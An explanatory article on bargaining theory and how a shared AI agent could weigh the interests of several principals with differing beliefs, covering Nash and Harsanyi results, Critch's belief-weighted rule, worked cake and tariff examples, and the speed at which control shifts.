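# How AI agents representing people could agree to divide control of the future

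## The bargaining problem and the terms it uses

Bargaining theory is the study of situations in which two or more parties can all gain from an agreement but each prefer a different one. Economists developed it to analyze wages, trade and monopolies. The same problem arises when an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts for several people whose wishes conflict, because somebody has to decide how much each person's wishes count.

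Andrew Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) gives two examples of this bargaining problem. In one, two nations, which may be allies or adversaries, must decide whether to deploy a single, extremely powerful AI system together. In the other, a couple buys a household robot and gives it conflicting commands. Both the nations and the couple need to agree on a rule for what the machine does when it cannot satisfy both owners.

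Nobody can force the parties to agree on a sharing rule. The couple can each buy a robot, though their disputes would then continue between the robots. The nations can each build their own system, and Critch expects them to do so in an arms race, with less time to check that either system is safe. A sharing rule therefore has to leave both sides better off than they would be acting separately. It also has to be simple enough to negotiate, since parties who find the talks too difficult will give up and act on their own.

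### Values, beliefs and fallbacks

A *principal* is a person, company or state on whose behalf an AI negotiates or acts. Treating a state as one principal is a simplification. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research problems, accepts this simplification when an institution is united enough for an AI system to model it as a single human, but leaves open how to tell whether it is.

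A *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how much a party values it. The party prefers gambles with a higher expected value, which is the average of the numbers weighted by their probabilities. If one partner puts a clean kitchen at 10, a clean hall at 4 and a dirty house at 0, she would rather toss a coin between the clean kitchen and the dirty house (an expected value of 5) than have the clean hall for certain. Nash (1950) explained in *The Bargaining Problem* that anyone can multiply all of a person's numbers by the same positive constant, or add a constant to them, and still describe the same preferences. So a gain of 6 for one partner and 3 for the other does not mean that the first gained more, unless someone has fixed a common unit.

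A *credence* is the probability a party assigns to a claim. For example, a government that thinks its rival is 70% likely to break a treaty has a credence of 0.7. A *prior* is a credence that a party holds when it makes the agreement, before any shared machine has observed anything. If the government's credence is 0.7 on the day of signing, its prior is 0.7, even if its spies' reports later change its credence.

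The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. For example, they might end up with two rival robots in one kitchen. Negotiators call this the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA.

An agreement is *Pareto optimal* if nobody can improve it for one party without making it worse for another. If the robot stands idle all afternoon while both owners want their shirts ironed, their agreement is not Pareto optimal. But a machine that serves the first owner and ignores the second can be, because any change in the second owner's favour would make the first worse off. Critch makes this point and adds that one would not expect two nations to agree to such a machine.

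*Ex ante* and *ex post* mean judged before and after the parties learn how things turned out. Fire insurance can be a good purchase ex ante but wasted money ex post if there is no fire. Similarly, an agreement can be Pareto optimal ex ante but not ex post, or the reverse. Critch judges agreements ex ante using each party's own credences, so an agreement counts as an improvement for a party if that party expects to gain from it. Some economists object to relying on each party's credences. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, reports an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people are sovereign over their tastes but that their beliefs about facts deserve no such deference.

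### The feasible set and three ways to choose from it

Agreements can be compared as points on a graph, with the first party's expected utility, u₁, on the horizontal axis and the second party's, u₂, on the vertical axis. The points that the two parties could reach together form the *feasible set*. The disagreement point (d₁, d₂) lies inside it, and the Pareto optimal agreements lie along its upper right edge, the Pareto frontier. A party that can walk away will refuse anything below its disagreement payoff, so only the part of the frontier above and to the right of the disagreement point matters.

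Nash assumed that the feasible set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. This assumption is justified if the parties can agree to toss a coin. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes a couple who cannot decide between the park and the cinema on a Sunday. If they toss a coin, each person's expected payoff is the average of their payoffs from the two outings, which puts the couple halfway along the line between those two points. Critch likewise lets the shared machine draw a random number before it acts.

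A *bargaining solution* is a rule that picks one agreement from the feasible set, given the disagreement point. Nash meant such a rule as a prediction of what rational bargainers will do, but it can also be read as a recommendation of the kind an arbitrator makes. The second reading is the relevant one for anyone designing a machine for two owners. On either reading, the rule uses only the utilities. Kıbrıs points out that two negotiations with the same feasible set and disagreement point therefore get the same answer, however different they are in substance. The result doesn't depend on whether a party owes its strong position to work, luck or threats, which is a serious limitation if people care about the difference.

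Three solutions dominate the literature. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains over disagreement:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

The solution of Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, starts from the most each party could hope for, a₁ and a₂, if the other got no less than its disagreement payoff. It is the point on the Pareto frontier at which both parties get the same fraction of their greatest possible gain:

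(u₁ − d₁) / (a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (a₂ − d₂)

The egalitarian solution, from Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, is the highest feasible point at which the gains themselves are equal:

u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂

Multiplying the gains, rather than adding them, gives some weight to the party who gains less. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. In the Nash solution, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so if Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56.

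Nash instead derived the product from four axioms. The solution must be Pareto optimal, give the parties equal payoffs when their positions are interchangeable (symmetry), and not depend on the units of either utility function (scale invariance). It must also stay the same if other agreements become unavailable (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

The proof starts with the feasible point that has the largest product of gains, and rescales both utilities so that this point becomes (1, 1) and the disagreement point becomes (0, 0). No feasible point then has utilities that sum to more than 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards such a point would raise the product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a square that is symmetric between the parties and has (1, 1) in the middle of its outer side. If the whole square were feasible, symmetry and Pareto optimality would select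 (1, 1). By independence, (1, 1) is still the solution when the infeasible points are removed.

Independence has drawn most of the criticism. Nash defended it by arguing that two people who consider a bargain fair, out of a large set of options, should be willing to promise not to pursue options they would have rejected anyway. Kalai and Smorodinsky looked at what happens when options are added instead. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) gives an example in which options are added to the feasible set and none are removed, yet the Nash solution moves from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65), leaving the second party worse off.

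To rule this out, Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with *individual monotonicity*. Suppose the feasible set expands so that party B can get at least as much as before for every payoff to party A, while A's best possible payoff stays the same. Then B must not end up worse off. Rachmilevitch explains in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* that, among solutions that satisfy a weak form of Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, only Nash's satisfies independence and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfies individual monotonicity.

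The egalitarian solution satisfies both, but it is not scale invariant. It can also miss gains that one party could have without the other losing anything. If the first party could get up to 2 and the second up to 1, with no conflict between them, requiring equal gains would limit both to 1.

A tariff negotiation shows how much the three can differ. In one of Kıbrıs's scenarios, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on European imports while it joins. The Union's utility is 1 − t and the country's is √t; the square root makes the country risk-averse. Both get 0 if the talks fail. Kıbrıs gives the Nash tariff, and the other figures follow from the formulas above. The second-to-last column shows the tariff after someone doubles all the Union's utility numbers, which doesn't change what the Union wants.

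| Solution | Tariff | Utilities (Union, country) | Tariff with the Union's units doubled | Axiom given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.33 | 0.67, 0.58 | 0.33 | Individual monotonicity |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.38 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.38 | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.61 | Scale invariance |

The egalitarian tariff jumps because equal gains are undefined until someone decides how much of one party's utility equals a unit of the other's. This is a problem for an AI agent that has to ask its principals what they want, because a principal can benefit by reporting its preferences in smaller units. If the Union halved its numbers, for example, the egalitarian tariff would fall to 0.17 in its favor.

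The Nash solution has a different bias, against parties that are averse to risk. If the country were indifferent to risk, with utility t instead of √t, the Nash tariff would be 0.5. Its risk aversion alone lowers the tariff to 0.33. Kıbrıs notes that, in general, a party's Nash payoff rises as its opponent becomes more averse to risk. In the tariff example, the country's risk aversion also lowers the tariff under the other two solutions, but by less.

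None of the three is obviously right, and two AI systems built around different ones may fail to reach any deal at all.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the weighted sum

The bargaining solutions choose a point, but a machine that will face thousands of decisions also needs a rule it can apply to each one. The classic candidate comes from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

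Greaves states the theorem with three conditions. First, each individual's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, so a utility function can represent it. Second, the overall ranking, made on behalf of everyone, satisfies the same axioms. Third, the overall ranking respects unanimity ex ante, meaning that if everyone finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, then A is at least as good overall, and if someone also finds A strictly better, then A is strictly better overall. Under these conditions, the sum of the individuals' expected utilities represents the overall ranking, given a suitable choice of unit for each person's utility, which amounts to a choice of weights.

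For two principals and one machine, Critch puts the result this way. If the principals share the same beliefs, a Pareto optimal policy is one that always takes the action with the highest expected value of

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the principals' utility functions, and w₁ and w₂ are fixed numbers, not negative, that add up to 1. These are the *priority weights*: the numbers by which a shared agent multiplies each principal's expected utility when it chooses an action. The reason is geometric. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Slide the line outwards across the feasible set and the last point it touches is on the frontier. Because the set is convex, some slope will find any given point on the frontier.

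Harsanyi's theorem does not specify which weights to use. The parties still have to bargain over them, and a bargaining solution can determine them. In the tariff example, a machine with weights of about 0.46 for the Union and 0.54 for the country would set a tariff of 0.33, the same as the Nash solution. With weights of about 0.45 and 0.55, it would set the Kalai-Smorodinsky tariff of 0.38.

The translation fails where the frontier is straight. Suppose both sides are risk-neutral, with utilities 1 − t and t from a tariff of t. Equal weights then make all tariffs equally good, and even slightly unequal weights give everything to one side. Critch lists such ties among the unsolved problems of his approach, because some of the tied points may give a party less than its disagreement payoff. He suggests adjusting the utility functions very slightly so that the frontier curves.

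The theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to outcomes. In Greaves's formula, each outcome x has a single probability p(x) shared by all individuals, who can differ only in their utilities, meaning how desirable they find each outcome. Critch and Russell (2017) showed in *Servant of Many Masters* that when principals have different priors, fixed weights are in general no longer Pareto optimal.

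Critch and Russell assume that the parties have already discussed their beliefs and still disagree. In their model, each principal knows the other's priors, has taken them into account, and doesn't want to revise its own any further. Two governments negotiating over a powerful AI system could easily be in that position. For instance, they might disagree about whether the system will work as its engineers promise, or whether the other side will keep its word.

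### Two negotiators or one shared agent

Principals who delegate to AI can do so in two ways, and the theory applies to them differently.

In the first arrangement, each principal has an *AI negotiator*, a system that bargains with another party on the principal's behalf. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes two companies that separately train such systems and then deploy them without explicit coordination. Each system pursues its own principal's interests, and the systems have no common objective. They bargain with each other after the principals have decided how to train them. If they fail to agree, the principals get the disagreement point.

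In the second arrangement, the principals have one *shared agent*. They first negotiate a policy, which is a complete plan for what the agent will do after every possible sequence of observations, and the agent then carries it out. Critch and Russell's definition allows the agent to be a robot, a web-based AI system or even a corporation. The priority weights apply to this arrangement, as does the question of whether they should change as the agent learns about the world. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* calls this arrangement "multi/single delegation", meaning several humans and one AI system. The pair of negotiators falls under "multi/multi delegation".

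The two can be combined. A pair of AI negotiators might bargain over the policy of a future shared agent, and if they failed, their principals might well end up with the separate, competing systems that Critch fears. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* describes several ways that a powerful system built for a single owner could gain more principals or be joined by other systems. Outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it once they see what it can do. Either would turn it into a shared agent. Its creators also have a financial reason to sell copies, and rival groups have reasons to build their own version, which would leave many principals with many systems.

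## Why efficiency favours the better predictor: a robot and a cake

Fixed priority weights stop being efficient once the principals disagree about facts, even facts that neither of them cares about. Critch shows this with a small example that Critch and Russell also use. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. It can give the whole cake to either of them or half to each. Each owner values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30.

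Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot and 10% sure that it will look green. Bob has these probabilities reversed. Neither cares about the colour. They must agree on the robot's policy before it sees the cake, and each knows what the other believes.

### A bet that both owners prefer

The obvious agreement is to cut the cake in half whatever it looks like, which is worth 20 to each owner. A coin toss for the whole cake would be worse, at 15 each. But suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. By their own credences, this policy is worth:

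Alice: 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

Bob: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27

The policy is a bet on the colour, and both owners prefer it to the even split. The extra 7 comes entirely from their disagreement. The amount of cake is unchanged, and one of them will certainly get none. If Bob shared Alice's credences, the policy would be worth only 3 to him and he would refuse it. Some economists would not count the bet as an improvement, because no shared belief would make it better than the even split for both owners.

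Critch and Russell compare the cake to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The bettors might never base an important decision on the answer, but the person holding the money has to look it up. Similarly, the robot has to pay attention to a colour that nobody cares about.

The bet can also keep the owners together. Suppose each could get 23 by leaving the partnership. An even split would then fail because it offers only 20, while the bet would succeed. In an interview with the podcast host Filan (2020), Critch gave keeping parties together as the main reason to care about Pareto optimality. A mediator rarely knows how good each side's alternatives are, so any gain the plan wastes might have been enough to stop someone from leaving.

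### Why no fixed weighting produces the bet

Suppose the robot always gives Alice's utility a weight of r and Bob's a weight of 1 − r. Once it has seen the cake, its three options have these weighted values:

- whole cake to Alice: 30r
- half each: 20r + 20(1 − r) = 20
- whole cake to Bob: 30(1 − r)

None of these values depends on the colour. If r is below 1/3, the third value is the highest, so Bob always gets the whole cake and Alice expects 0. If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always cuts the cake in half and both owners expect 20. If r is above 2/3, Alice always gets the whole cake and Bob expects 0. In every case, at least one owner expects less than the 27 they would expect from the bet.

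That leaves the two boundary values, where two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them. When r is 1/3, the tie is between half each and the whole cake to Bob. The robot could cut a red cake in half and give Bob all of a green one, which is worth 18 to Alice and 29 to Bob. But however it breaks the tie, Alice never gets more than half a cake, so she can't expect more than 20. When r is 2/3, the same limit applies to Bob.

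Choosing a different r cannot solve this, because the bet requires a robot that favours Alice after red and Bob after green, and a fixed weight can favour only one of them.

### From random mixing to Bayes' rule

The cake example involves one observation and one action, but the theorem covers any finite number of both. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, by Desai, Critch and Russell, contains the tidiest proof. In their model, each principal has a complete description of the agent's task: the states the world can be in, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the probability of each observation in each state, and a utility for every sequence of states. Computer scientists call this a partially observable Markov decision process. The principals have to agree on which actions and observations are possible and on the number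 of steps, but they can disagree about the probabilities, the utilities and even which states exist.

The proof begins by letting the agent choose its policy at random, which makes the feasible set convex. The agent chooses once, before its first observation, and follows that policy to the end. The set stays convex even when the principals hold different beliefs, because they agree on the probability of choosing each policy.

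As before, a straight line that touches the edge of the set at a Pareto optimal point gives the weights w₁ and w₂, and the policy at that point maximises

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

Here E₁[U₁] is Alice's expected utility under her own credences, and E₂[U₂] is Bob's expected utility under his. If both expectations used the same credences, this would be Harsanyi's formula.

Conversely, any policy that maximises the sum is Pareto optimal if both weights are positive. But if Alice's weight is zero, the robot could maximise the sum and still throw away cake that Alice wanted and Bob did not. Critch's first paper avoids this problem by using a weaker definition of Pareto optimality, under which a policy fails only if some other policy is better for both principals.

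For the cake, maximising the sum leads to one of five policies, depending on Alice's starting weight:

| Alice's starting weight | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 0.05 to 0.18 | Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 0.18 to 0.82 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 0.82 to 0.95 | All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 |
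| Above 0.95 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

The bet is the best policy across most of the range. If both owners would get 0 without an agreement, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions also select it.

The weights in this sum never change, because they apply to whole policies as the principals judge them in advance. The shift appears only in what the robot should do after it has seen something. To work that out, Desai and colleagues treat the weights as probabilities. Suppose a hidden coin is tossed at the start, and it lands on 1 with probability w₁ and on 2 with probability w₂. If it lands on 1, the world works as Alice believes and the goal is to satisfy her; if it lands on 2, the same is true for Bob. For an agent that cannot see the coin, the expected utility of any policy is w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], the same sum as before. Finding a Pareto optimal policy for two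 principals is therefore the same problem as finding the best policy for one agent that is unsure how the coin landed.

A weight in a negotiation can also serve as a probability, and *Complete Class*, an essay on the foundations of decision theory, explains why. Statisticians call a decision rule admissible if no other rule does better in some possible world without doing worse in another. If there are finitely many worlds and actions, every admissible rule maximises expected utility for some prior over the worlds, and the proof uses the same kind of line. Replacing the possible worlds with people turns the prior into a set of priority weights.

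The remaining steps are standard for a single agent. By Bellman's principle of optimality, the agent can judge each action by its expected utility given what has happened so far, and ignore histories that did not occur. In the imaginary world, that expected utility is Alice's multiplied by the probability that the coin landed on 1, plus Bob's multiplied by the probability that it landed on 2. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the revised probability for principal j:

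wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations) / [w₁ × P₁(observations) + w₂ × P₂(observations)]

The bottom of this fraction is the same whichever action the agent takes next, so leaving it out does not change which action is best. What remains is Critch's theorem. A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if there are starting weights for which, at every step i and after every history, it chooses α to maximise

w₁ × P₁(o₁…oᵢ | do(a₁…aᵢ₋₁)) × E₁[U₁ | hᵢ, α] + w₂ × P₂(o₁…oᵢ | do(a₁…aᵢ₋₁)) × E₂[U₂ | hᵢ, α]

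The symbols have these meanings:

- o₁…oᵢ are the agent's observations so far, including the one at the current step, i.
- a₁…aᵢ₋₁ are the actions it has already taken.
- hᵢ is the agent's history, made up of those observations and actions.
- α is what the agent does now, which can be a single action or a random choice among several.
- w₁ and w₂ are the priority weights that the principals agreed on at the start.
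- P₁(o₁…oᵢ | do(a₁…aᵢ₋₁)) is the probability that principal 1's prior gave to those observations, supposing the agent took those actions. The "do" means that the agent's own choices don't count as evidence for or against anybody's beliefs.
- E₁[U₁ | hᵢ, α] is the utility that principal 1 would expect after learning the history, if the agent did α now and kept to its policy afterwards.
- P₂ and E₂[U₂] are the same quantities for principal 2.

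The formula is recursive because the expected utilities at one step depend on what the agent will do later. Solving the last step first and working backwards gives the policy. With more than two principals, the sum has more terms.

This is the *belief-weighted rule*, in which the agent multiplies each principal's priority weight by the probability that principal had given to what the agent then observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake looks red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving the whole cake to Alice now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, cutting it in half scores 10, and giving it to Bob scores 1.5, so Alice gets the cake. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. They would be reversed after a green cake, so the rule reproduces the bet.

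The robot estimates what an action is worth to each person using that person's own beliefs, so it doesn't need an opinion about who is right. If Alice were sure that the cake contained nuts that would make her ill, the robot would count a slice as bad for her, even if Bob were equally sure that it contained none.

If the principals have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are equal after every history. The agent can divide both terms by that common factor and is left with Harsanyi's weighted sum, with the original weights. Alice and Bob would then have nothing to bet on, and a robot with equal weights would cut the cake in half whatever the cake's colour.

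### When the weights move but the shares do not

A higher priority weight does not always bring a larger share of the cake. Suppose half a cake were worth 28 to each owner instead of 20, and a whole cake still 30. Both owners would then prefer the even split, worth 28, to the bet, worth 27. The belief-weighted rule gives the same answer. After a red cake, Alice's weight still almost doubles, to 0.9, but giving her the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while cutting it in half scores 28, so she gets no extra cake.

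An observer could not tell this robot from one with fixed equal weights, since both cut every cake in half. The theorem describes how an efficient agent behaves and doesn't require the agent to store or revise any weights.

The even split can also be better than the bet if the owners disagree less. If each owner were only 60% sure of their colour, the bet would be worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each, less than the original 20 for half a cake. In general, with equal starting weights, the even split is better than the bet whenever half a cake is worth more than 30 times each owner's confidence.

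This protection can fail if one person starts with much more weight. Suppose half a cake is worth 28 but Alice starts with a weight of 0.7. If the cake is red, her weight rises to about 0.95, and the robot gives her the whole cake because 0.95 × 30 is more than 28. For the robot to split the cake evenly at any weight, half a cake would have to be worth as much to Alice as a whole one.

Resources follow the weights more closely when the agent can divide them into shares of any size. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, an online economics lecture, models two people who share a fixed quantity of a good in every period. If each person's utility is the logarithm of what they consume, each person's share equals their current weight. Under those assumptions, Alice would get 90% of the cake and Bob 10% if it turned out to be red. If the two people have identical beliefs, the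 original split never changes.

Critch told Filan that few researchers before 2017 had combined differing beliefs with decisions over time. Economists who study markets are an exception. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) describes traders with different beliefs who divide a single good in each period. Every Pareto optimal division maximises a weighted sum of the traders' expected utilities, each calculated using that trader's own beliefs. If the traders have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, their shares of wealth change exactly as a Bayesian's probabilities do.

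*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) also suggests that the protection from diminishing returns is often temporary. In any Pareto optimal allocation in the paper's model, only beliefs and patience determine which consumers still have a share in the long run. A consumer's dislike of risk affects how much they consume along the way, but not whether they keep a share. These results assume, among other things, that people always want more of the good, so they would not apply to an Alice who has no use for the second half of the cake.

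The rule also rewards a narrower kind of accuracy than "better predictor" suggests. Only predictions about what the agent observes can change the weights, so Bob gains nothing from being right about things the robot never sees. Because the change depends only on the probability each principal gave to what happened, a lucky guess at 90% counts as much as a well-founded forecast at 90%.

### Settled bets or learned values

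Critch offers two ways to understand the shifting weights. One is to see the agent as settling bets. In Critch's example, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. It makes sense for Alice to ask for more influence over the agent if the Horsemen appear and to offer Bob more if they don't. With equal starting weights, the belief-weighted rule would give Alice a weight of about 0.82 if they appear and 0.11 if they don't.

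Both are happy to sign because each expects to win. Alice expects to end up with a weight of about 0.75 on average, and Bob expects the same for himself, although the two weights always add up to 1. In Critch's account, a policy is not yet Pareto optimal if it could be changed to include another bet that both principals would like to make. A Pareto optimal policy for a long-lived agent therefore amounts to a long series of bets, one for each observation on which the principals' predictions differ.

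The other reading takes the hidden coin more literally. In the imaginary world, the coin decides both how the world works and whose utility function is the right one to pursue, so a robot gathering evidence about the coin appears to be learning whose values are right. Critch calls this reading "a bit unnatural", because the coin is a fiction that links what is true to what ought to be. In reality, a red cake is some evidence that Alice is good at predicting colours, but not that she deserves the cake.

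Critch suggests that the reading might still describe something about people. Someone could be acting, roughly and without knowing it, as a compromise between several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values. When events supported one outlook's beliefs, its values would gain influence too. To the person, this might feel like answering a moral question by observing the world.

The bet reading is the better guide for people designing a shared machine, because it makes clear where the starting weights come from. Weights serve a different purpose when an AI is genuinely uncertain about values. *Geometric UDT*, an essay from 2025, describes an AI that gives even odds to two hypotheses, that humans value puppies or that they value rainbows. Rainbows are slightly easier to produce, so they score 100 if humans value them, while puppies score 90 if humans value them. The essay assumes that each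 hypothesis also places full value on what the AI would have made if the other hypothesis had been true. An AI that fixes its whole policy in advance then expects 100 from always making rainbows and only 95 from finding out what humans value and making that, so it would make rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies.

The essay proposes letting the hypotheses bargain using the Nash solution, which replaces the AI's "honest prior" with a "fair prior" that gives each hypothesis something. Alice and Bob's starting weights resemble the fair prior. They come from a settlement between two owners, and nobody has to believe that Alice's values have a 50% chance of being correct.

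### Why Critch does not recommend the rule

According to Critch's papers, principals who want a Pareto optimal policy must accept the shifting weights. But in the interview, Critch told Filan that the result "is not normative" and added, "I don't think that's how you should do things."

The objection is that someone may agree to a plan because of a false belief and then lose out. Critch used the podcast itself as an example. Suppose a guest agrees to an interview believing that the recording software is safe, while the host knows that the company behind it does not respect privacy. Both like the plan when they agree to it, but the guest then loses out, and might never have agreed without that false belief. With a shared AI system, this could happen at every step for as long as the system runs.

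Critch therefore sees a trade-off between cooperation and fairness. Letting the weights shift makes the deal more attractive in advance, which matters if the alternative is an arms race or a war. But it does so partly by exploiting some people's mistakes. Critch worries that somebody will simply run the formula, and that people will sign up for a system that looks excellent to all of them but later strips some of them of influence. Critch would add fairness as a constraint, but said the right balance was still unknown.

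Filan replied that people already live with institutions of this kind. The stock market rewards traders who know more, and most people seem to tolerate it. Critch disputed that most people tolerate it, citing the Occupy Wall Street protests, and said that the market concentrates resources among those who predict it best. Filan also noted that an investor who knows little can buy a fund that holds the whole market, but agreed that this option doesn't carry over to shared AI systems. The closest equivalent would be for Bob to tell the robot to use Alice's credences for both of them. With equal weights, it would then cut the cake in half. But Bob is 90% sure that the cake will be green, so he would see this as giving up 7 for nothing.

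*Complete Class* compares Critch's rule with futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal that people should vote on values and bet on beliefs. Under futarchy, someone who bets badly loses money but keeps an equal vote on what the society should aim for, whereas under Critch's rule they lose voting weight. *Complete Class* calls this "perhaps, rather harsh" as a system of government, and notes that Critch does not propose it as one.

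*Complete Class* also suggests why the results might be less harsh in practice. People who don't want to risk all their influence would not bet all of it, and people who care about each other would look after the losers. Utility functions can include both concerns. If Alice would hate to see Bob get no cake, or if both of them dread ending up with nothing, half a cake is worth more to them and they are more likely to keep the even split.

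Fear of losing protects people only from losses they think could happen to them, so it protects them less as they grow more certain. At 90% confidence, half a cake has to be worth more than 27 to keep Alice and Bob from betting. At 99%, it has to be worth more than 29.7, almost as much as the whole cake. Anyone who is certain and wrong will agree to stake nearly everything.

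## How fast control moves when a shared agent keeps observing

The robot with the cake makes one observation, but a machine that works for two owners over several years would make millions of them. Under the belief-weighted rule, each observation can move the priority weights further.

### An agent on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tested the rule in FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid one square at a time and earns a reward when it reaches a goal. They gave the grid two kinds of goal, marked 1 and 2. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach a goal marked 1 and is certain that every move will work as intended. Principal 2 wants it to reach a goal marked 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 20% chance of carrying the agent to a neighbouring square it did not choose. The agent can always see which square it is on.

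The researchers computed one approximately optimal policy and ran it in both worlds. On firm ice, the agent first headed for goal 2 in the top right corner. Each successful move lowered Principal 2's weight, because Principal 2 had given success a probability of only 0.8. After eight successes in a row, the agent turned and headed down to goal 1. If the two principals had started with equal weights, Principal 1's weight would have been about 86% by then.

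On slippery ice, the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had given slipping a probability of zero, so Principal 1's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. Nothing the agent saw later could have raised that weight, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

On firm ice, the weights moved a little with every step, but the agent's behaviour changed all at once. Desai and colleagues examined how this would look to the losing side, Principal 2, which might be tempted to end the cooperation. At each point on the route, they simulated the rest of the journey 100 times in the world that Principal 2 believed in and averaged the rewards. Principal 2's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned and then fell sharply, so Principal 2 had little warning. It makes sense that the expected reward stayed high, because Principal 2 thought each new move had a one in five chance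 of a slip, which would have settled the matter in Principal 2's favour.

The three reviewers of Desai and colleagues' paper liked the theory more than the test. One asked for more experiments. Two noted that the agent in the test could see its whole situation, although the theorem covers agents that see only part of it. One of these two also objected to the name "negotiable reinforcement learning", because the agent calculates its policy from models it already has rather than learning from rewards. The remaining reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, because they often prefer a fairer agreement. This reviewer also doubted that people could or would state their beliefs precisely enough for the agent to use.

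One reviewer also thought the rule would discourage lying, since a principal benefits from giving the agent a model that predicts well. Critch is less confident and lists honesty among the unsolved problems, because principals might misstate their beliefs to exaggerate how much the agent's decisions affect them. Both points can be true, since a lie tends to reduce the liar's weight only if it is about something the agent will observe.

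### The speed of the shift

Suppose a shared agent checks a sensor at regular intervals, and each check has a 60% chance of detecting a signal, independent of earlier checks. Alice expects a signal 60% of the time and Bob expects one 50% of the time. Each signal multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Each check without a signal multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

Logarithms turn these multiplications into additions. A signal adds 0.182 to the natural logarithm of the ratio, and a missing signal subtracts 0.223. The average change per observation is therefore

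0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 = 0.020

The general formula uses *relative entropy*, a measure of how badly a set of credences p predicts outcomes whose true probabilities are q:

D(q, p) = the sum, over all outcomes o, of q(o) × ln[q(o) / p(o)]

It is zero if the credences are exactly right and positive otherwise. The expected change in the logarithm of the weight ratio is the sum of q(o) × ln[p_Alice(o) / p_Bob(o)]. Dividing both credences by q(o) leaves this unchanged and splits it into two relative entropies:

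expected change per observation = D(q, p_Bob) − D(q, p_Alice)

So control shifts at a rate equal to the difference between the two parties' prediction errors, which here are zero for Alice and 0.020 for Bob. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) derives the same expression for the wealth of two investors who each stick to a fixed strategy.

A typical run of 100 observations contains 60 signals. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, the logarithm of the ratio of her weight to his is then about 2.0, so the ratio is about 7.5 and Alice has 88% of the weight. After about 230 observations, she typically has 99%.

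Luck still matters a lot at this stage. If the signal appears 65 times in 100, Alice has 98% of the control, but if it appears 55 times, the two are almost level. Bob is ahead in about 18% of runs after 100 observations and in about 6% after 230, even though Alice is exactly right.

The next table shows how the speed depends on Bob's error. The true frequency is still 60%, and Alice still knows it.

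| Bob expects a signal | Bob's relative entropy | Observations until Alice typically has 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 59% of the time | 0.0002 | about 22,000 |
| 55% | 0.005 | about 900 |
| 50% | 0.020 | about 230 |
| 40% | 0.081 | about 57 |
| 90% | 0.311 | about 15 |
| 99% | 1.175 | about 4 |

For small errors, halving the error makes the process take about four times as long. Easley and colleagues prove more generally that, against an accurate rival, an investor whose best hypothesis is wrong by ε can expect to keep more than half of the wealth for a time of order 1/ε² at most. Overconfidence shifts control much faster. If Bob is 99% sure a signal will appear, each time it doesn't, the ratio moves by a factor of 40 in Alice's favour.

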